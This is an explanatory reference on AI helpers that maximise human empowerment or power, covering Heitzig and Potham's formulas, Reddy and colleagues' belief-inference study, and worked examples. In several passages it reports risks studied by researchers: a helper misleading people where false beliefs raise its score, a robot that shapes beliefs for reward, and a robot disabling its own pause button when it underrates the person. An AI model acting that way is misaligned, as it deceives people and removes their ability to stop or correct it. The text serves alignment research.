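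Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and an action would raise one to 4 bits and reduce the other to 0. A helper that maximises the plain sum takes the action, because the sum rises from 2 to 4 bits. A helper that maximises combined power with $\xi = 1$ refuses, because combined power falls from 0 to about −0.09. Heitzig and Potham prove that with this setting, if both people start with 1 bit, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0. With larger values of $\xi$, gains to several people at once can't make up for it either.

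The helper also models other people differently. To calculate one person's power, it predicts everyone else's actions using policies that depend on their goals, then averages over the goals they might have. This takes into account that a bystander probably has a goal, without the helper having to know what it is. In the corridor example, if the bystander is equally likely to be heading for either end, the probability that they reach the doorway in three steps is one half, compared with one in eight under the random model.

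Heitzig and Potham analyse this approach only in small theoretical cases and leave large environments and tests with real people to later work. They assume that the helper already has a model of how people behave given their goals, and warn that training could make this model convenient but inaccurate, which would lead to "wishful thinking". A model in which bystanders always step aside would be convenient because the helper could give the recipient the whole corridor and record no loss to anyone.

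People also have to predict one another, and they can be wrong too. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, keeps a person's beliefs about others separate from the helper's. The helper uses the person's beliefs to predict what they will try to do, and its own to predict whether they will succeed. If a recipient wrongly thinks that a corridor is always crowded, they won't use it, and clearing it of boxes adds little to their power until someone tells them it is usually empty of people. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a helper with this objective might choose to mislead people rather than correct them where false beliefs about one another would help them reach more of their goals, for instance by getting them to cooperate.

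## Abilities the person does not know of or would not use

A person walks into the lobby of a building they have never visited. The ground floor has three rooms, including the lobby. The only way to the five upper floors is a lift. Its door looks like a cupboard door, and crates block it. A locked gate closes off a garden with three places to sit. A helper with a perfect map has time to clear the crates or unlock the gate, but not both.

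On the map, clearing the crates lets the person reach eight places, or $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment, and unlocking the gate lets them reach six, or 2.58 bits, so the helper clears the crates. But the person sees a cupboard and stays on the ground floor, where they have three places to go, or 1.58 bits.

In this example, made up for this reference, the helper is right about the building and the person's body. The person could open the door and press a button. The helper's mistake is to leave out what the person believes about the building and what they would do if they wanted to go upstairs. The table counts only the places the person would reach if they wanted to.

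| The person | Clear the lift (bits) | Unlock the garden (bits) | Clear the lift and point it out (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know of the lift | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3 |
| Knows of it and would use it | 3 | 2.58 | 3 |
| Knows of it but never takes lifts | 1.58 | 2.58 | 1.58 |

A helper that can't speak should clear the lift only if it is more than 71% sure that the person knows of it and would use it. The helper can't tell the top row from the bottom row by watching the person, who never goes near the lift in either case. A helper that infers ability from observed behaviour would get the right score of 1.58 bits for both, but it would also treat bricking up the lift as harmless.

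### Working out what someone believes from what they do

Methods that infer people's goals usually attribute people's mistakes to random noise or a known bias. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead assume that the person acts sensibly but has the wrong idea of what their actions do. They call this idea the person's internal dynamics model and estimate it from behaviour.

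A program normally learns dynamics from records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Such records can't reveal what a mistaken person expected, because the state that followed comes from the real world. Reddy and colleagues therefore work backwards from the choice of action. They assume that the person picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

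$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $T$ is the internal model, which may differ from the real dynamics. The program adjusts $T$ and $Q$ together to maximize the probability of the observed actions, with a penalty wherever they do not satisfy the equation.

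Suppose a visitor comes from a country where the ground floor is floor 1, but the lift in this building numbers it 0. The visitor wants the floor just above the ground floor, presses 2 and ends up one floor too high. If reaching the right floor is worth 3 and any other floor 0, someone who is off by one is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely to press 2 as someone who knows the numbering. After three such presses, each for a different floor, the ratio is about 8,100.

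This works only under several assumptions.

- The program knows the task. If it didn't know which floor the visitor wanted, pressing 2 would fit someone who knows the numbering and wants floor 2. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle learn without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes it too hard to find the correct internal model.
- The person does several tasks. From one task, the program could conclude that the visitor believes button 2 goes to the floor above, and it would have no evidence about the other buttons. In the worst case, it settles on an internal model in which whatever the person does leads straight to the target.
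- The person's beliefs stay the same while the program collects data. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it hard to control.
- The person acts nearly optimally, given those beliefs.

They also test an optional restriction, the action intent prior, which treats each of the person's actions as an attempt at one of the real actions. For example, pressing button 2 might mean "do what button 1 really does". This rules out internal models in which a lift button takes the visitor to the street.

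Once the program has the internal model, it no longer needs to know the task. When the person gives command $a^h$, it works out where they expect to end up and executes the real action that comes closest:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(\cdot \mid s, a^h)\,\|\,T^{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s, a')\big).$$

The visitor presses 2, and the lift goes to floor 1.

### Scrambled keys and missing inertia

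Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users whose false beliefs they had chosen. Each of the 49 cells in a seven-by-seven grid was the target of one task, and the program was given 1,000 of the user's attempts at each task. The user had mixed up the four direction keys, either in the same way everywhere or differently in different cells. The program recovered the beliefs much more easily when the mix-up was the same everywhere, and it became more accurate with more tasks. The action intent prior helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere but had varying effects when it differed between cells.

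In the second test, the user moved a point on a plane with arrow keys that set its acceleration, but believed that they set its velocity. As a result, the point swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The program correctly inferred that the user ignored inertia, and with the corrected controls the point tended to move directly to the target.

A helper that ignores a person's false beliefs can misjudge what the person wants. In the third test, a standard method for inferring rewards assumed that the users with mixed-up keys knew what the keys did, and it learned the wrong rewards. It learned accurate ones when it instead used an internal model inferred in an earlier step. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method.

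An empowerment helper would have found nothing to fix in the grid because, as in the two-button example, rewiring the keys does not change empowerment. Correcting the keys can even lower empowerment if two commands then produce the same real action, as might happen when someone believes that two buttons do the same thing.

### Twelve people and a slower lander

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the game Du and colleagues later used for their copilot. There were nine tasks, one for each possible landing site. After a short practice, each person played 45 games with corrected controls and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. The internal model was a weighting over 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed.

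Game speed mattered most. The program inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which fits how often they crashed. Correction significantly raised their rate of successful landings and lowered their crash rate (both $p < 0.0001$). The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. They also rated statements on the same 7-point scale as the players in Du and colleagues' study.

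| Statement | Without correction | With correction | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | below 0.001 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | below 0.01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | above 0.05 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | below 0.01 |

We would expect the results in the last two rows if the method works as described. Players felt that the game did more of what they meant, even though the program was replacing some of their commands.

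The study is good evidence that the correction helps, but weaker evidence that the players held the inferred belief. Someone with slow reactions also does better in a slower game, even if they know how fast the real one is. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too much to compute. They did not compare the correction with a copilot that simply slowed the lander down. Each player's assistance was based on the pooled games of earlier players, not their own, and a model fitted afterwards to the player's own games came out the same.

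The difference hardly matters when a helper corrects the controls, but it matters a lot when a helper explains something, because telling people the game's true speed would help only those who had it wrong. The method is also limited in scale. The internal models in the continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and a model of a person's beliefs about a building would need many more.

### Later work on mistaken beliefs

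*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) addresses a similar problem by inferring what an agent thinks from how it forages. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) drops the assumption that beliefs are fixed. It treats a person's internal model as a state that changes with what the person observes. Because a robot's actions affect those observations, the robot can plan to change the person's beliefs. In experiments with simulated people, the robot did this for both teaching and assistance. It changes beliefs in whatever way earns it reward, so whether it teaches or misleads depends on the reward.

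*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, then simplifies it by assuming that the person knows the environment perfectly. In the lobby, that assumption would lead an observer to misjudge the goal. Suppose a newcomer is equally likely to want the ground floor or an upper floor. Someone who knows of the lift takes it 90% of the time if they want to go up and 5% otherwise. If the newcomer walks past, an observer who assumes they know of the lift puts the chance that they want to go up at about 10%. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance they don't know of it puts the chance that they want to go up at 36%.

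### Correct, inform or leave out

Correcting the controls is one of three things a helper can do once it has worked out what a person believes. This helps a visitor who presses the wrong button, but not someone who mistakes the lift for a cupboard, because that person never gives a command for the helper to correct.

If the score leaves out options the person does not know of, the helper unlocks the garden. If the helper is wrong and the person does know of the lift, they lose 0.42 bits, whereas they lose a full bit if the helper wrongly assumes they know. But a helper that leaves out unknown options has no reason to keep the lift working, and as long as it treats the person's beliefs as fixed, it has no reason to tell them about the lift either.

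If the person doesn't know about the lift but would use it, informing them gives them the most empowerment, 3 bits. To work this out, the helper needs a state that includes the person's beliefs and a dynamics model that predicts how a sign or a remark would change them. The score should count only options that exist and that the person knows about. If it counted every option the person believed in, the helper could raise the score by putting a "Lift" sign on a cupboard.

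The helper can be wrong about why the person avoids the lift. If the helper knows that someone has an appointment on the fourth floor, and that person phones from the lobby to cancel, Reddy and colleagues' method would attribute this to a false belief about the building, because the method treats the reward as known and that reward doesn't include a fear of lifts. The helper can check this explanation with little effort by pointing out the lift, since a person who still doesn't use it probably has another reason.

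### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, described earlier for bystanders, gives the lift no value if the person wouldn't use it to go up. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham calculate person $h$'s capability for goal $g$ step by step. It is 1 in any state where the goal holds. In any other state, as long as the interaction continues, it is

$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big],$$

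where the expectation covers what the person would do with that goal, what the robot will do, and what other people would do on average over their own goals. The discount $\gamma_h$ is slightly below 1, so delay lowers the value. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a goal that the person is sure to reach in 20 steps counts as 0.82.

With $\zeta = 2$, the earlier formula for individual power adds up the squares of these capabilities and takes the logarithm. The final step combines $P$, the combined power of everyone present, over time:

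$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Each moment adds a penalty that grows as power falls, so a period of high power only partly makes up for a period of low power. With $\eta = \rho = 1$ and no discounting, two moments with 2 bits of power each give $L = 1$, while 3 bits followed by 1 bit give $L = 0.68$. A larger $\rho$ makes the robot more averse to uncertainty.

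In the lobby, let $q$ be the probability that the person finds and uses the lift when they want to reach an upper floor. Without discounting, clearing the crates gives them $\log_2(3 + 5q^2)$ bits of individual power. If $q = 0$, this is still only 1.58 bits. Pointing out the lift raises it to 3 bits if they are then sure to use it. A helper with this objective therefore has a reason to mention the lift, provided its model predicts that people respond to being told.

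The robot might also escort the person to the lift every time, which raises $q$ just as much until the robot breaks down. To discourage such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the world model include a small chance at each step that the robot stops working. Pointing out the lift then scores higher than escorting the person to it.

### The person the robot assumes

Heitzig and Potham offer a simple model of the policy that the measure assumes the person follows under each goal. With some probability $\nu_h$ the person acts out of habit, and otherwise they follow the Boltzmann policy with a rationality parameter $\beta_h$. The calculation also includes the person's beliefs about other people, including social norms.

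The model treats someone who always walks past lifts out of habit as unable to use them. If the person acts out of habit 90% of the time, $q$ is 0.1, and the formula squares it. The lift then adds only 0.02 bits to the person's calculated empowerment, so a helper could block it with almost no reduction in that total. The person might reasonably object that they would take the lift if it really mattered. To represent this, the model would have to let $\nu_h$ depend on the goal. The formulas allow this, but someone has to know for which goals the person would break the habit.

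In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham also assume that people are extremely cautious about the robot and expect it to respond to any action they consider in the worst way it has not ruled out. As with people's beliefs about one another, the robot uses this assumption only to predict what people will try to do.

Heitzig and Potham say they make the assumption to get the robot to commit itself, not for realism. In their example, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person fears the worst from both and presses one at random. Even if the robot secretly plans to respond sensibly, each task gets done only half the time the person wants it, which with $\zeta = 2$ is worth $\log_2(2 \times 0.5^2) = -1$ bit. If the robot simply does A, the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and the person reads the labels correctly, they have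 1 bit. Labelling beats simply doing A if the person presses the right button more than 71% of the time.

Assuming that the person expects the worst from the robot causes trouble when the robot can't make a believable promise. Suppose the robot can hold a heavy door, and the person would gladly walk through. The model assumes they expect the robot to let go, so it predicts that they will stay away, and the robot calculates that holding the door achieves nothing. The 2026 formulas no longer contain the worst case. Instead, the proof that commitments are beneficial assumes that the person is perfectly rational and treats everything the robot hasn't ruled out as possible.

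Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a grid with one robot, one simulated person and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it didn't know the person's goal. It had first learned a model of how the person would pursue each goal, and the simulated person followed that model during training. The test therefore shows that the objective can produce useful help when the robot's model of the person is correct.

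### When the assumed person is too capable or not capable enough

The formulas can be used to calculate the loss caused by a wrong human model in some simple cases. The calculations here were made for this reference, with $\zeta = 2$.

In the lobby, clearing the crates gives the person more empowerment than unlocking the garden if $q$ is above 0.77. A helper that assumes $q$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 clears the crates and leaves the person with 1.79 bits instead of 2.58. If the helper makes the opposite mistake, it unlocks the garden for someone who would have found the lift, which leaves them with 0.23 bits less than if it had cleared the crates.

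Heitzig and Potham show that the helper should limit the number of options it offers, because a person with limited rationality makes more mistakes when there are more options. The best number is about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, which gives 6 options for a person with $\beta_h = 2$ and 19 for a more reliable person with $\beta_h = 3$. The less reliable person loses 0.41 bits if offered 19 options, and the more reliable one loses 0.46 bits if offered 6. The result assumes that the person is equally likely to choose each extra option by mistake. An extra entry in an alphabetical list probably does much less harm.

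They also calculate how often the robot should ask for confirmation before it obeys. With a 10% error rate and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the 2026 version has the robot ask once. The 2025 version had it ask twice, because it didn't discount the final successful round. By the 2026 formula, a robot that assumes an error rate of only 1% obeys without asking. If the true rate is 10%, the discounted probability that the person gets what they wanted is then 0.89 instead of 0.96.

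| Decision | True and assumed values | Loss if the helper overrates the person (bits) | Loss if it underrates them (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift or garden | $q$ of 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Length of a menu | $\beta_h$ of 2 and 3 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Asking for confirmation | Error rates of 10% and 1% | 0.23 | less than 0.01 |

The three cases leave out the worst effect of underrating people, which looks like the safer mistake in two of them. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can disable its own pause button. Pausing the robot deprives the person of its help for a while. In their calculation, the person has a power score of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot keeps the button working if it expects the probability that the person will use it to be below about 1 in 11 per step.

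By the same formula, the limit drops to about 1 in 100 if the robot believes that the person would score 50 without it. So if the person pauses the robot 5% of the time and would manage nearly as well alone, a robot with a correct model leaves the button on, but one that underrates the person switches it off. The person then can't stop the robot while someone corrects the model.

Some decisions depend on probabilities too small to estimate. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put someone in a permanent coma. In one of their calculations, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below roughly one in a million per step. A robot could not realistically observe a particular person enough to learn whether their chance is above or below that threshold, so its decision depends on the policy it assumes for them.

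### Choosing the best-looking action less often

A robot that always takes the action with the highest score will also take one whose score is highest only because of an error. Heitzig and Potham therefore have it choose at random, with a preference for high scores:

$$\pi_r(a) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(a)},$$

where $Q_r(a)$ is the long-term power, in bits, that the robot expects after action $a$. The parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strictly it maximises. They describe this as a trade-off between the risk of actions that the measure correctly rates as disempowering and the risk of actions that only seem empowering, whether because the model is wrong or because the measure misses some part of what power is.

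How much this helps depends on how good the wrong action looks. The table, calculated from the formula, gives the probability that the robot picks the wrong one of two actions. The grid experiment used $\beta_r = 5$.

| Apparent lead of the wrong action (bits) | $\beta_r = 1$ | $\beta_r = 5$ | $\beta_r = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 59% | 80% |
| 0.23 | 54% | 69% | 96% |
| 1 | 67% | 97% | over 99.9% |
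| 2 | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the lobby, the helper that assumes $q = 0.9$ rates the lift 0.23 bits above the garden. If only the situation right after its action counts, a helper with $\beta_r = 5$ chooses randomly, clearing the crates 69% of the time and unlocking the garden otherwise. If the true $q$ is 0.3, the person then loses 0.55 bits on average, compared with 0.80 if the helper always cleared the crates. If the error were large enough to create an apparent lead of 1 bit, the random choice would hardly protect the person.

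The robot can't tell whether an action that looks better really is better, so it also passes up good actions. If $q$ really is 0.9, the same robot unlocks the garden 31% of the time, and the person loses 0.07 bits on average. The loss grows with the number of inferior actions. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that looks 1 bit worse than the best is 32 times less likely to be chosen, but if there are 32 such actions, the robot picks one of them half the time.

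The risk of a destructive action also adds up over repeated choices. If such an action looks 2 bits worse than the only alternative, a robot with $\beta_r = 5$ takes it about once in a thousand steps, and over 1,000 steps it has a 62% chance of taking it at least once. Heitzig and Potham found a version of this problem in an example where a robot opens boxes of switches to give people more control, and some switches destroy the world. They suggest that the robot plan as if its later choices will be quite random, so that it stays away from such switches, and then act less randomly than it assumed.

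If a designer can name the error, it is better to score each possibility separately, as in the two-button example. A helper that is unsure whether $q$ is 0.3 or 0.9 should then clear the crates only if it is at least 77% sure of the higher value, and otherwise always unlock the garden. That leaves random choice for errors that nobody has thought of. But to choose $\beta_r$, a designer would need to know how large the apparent lead will be, and nobody knows that for such errors.
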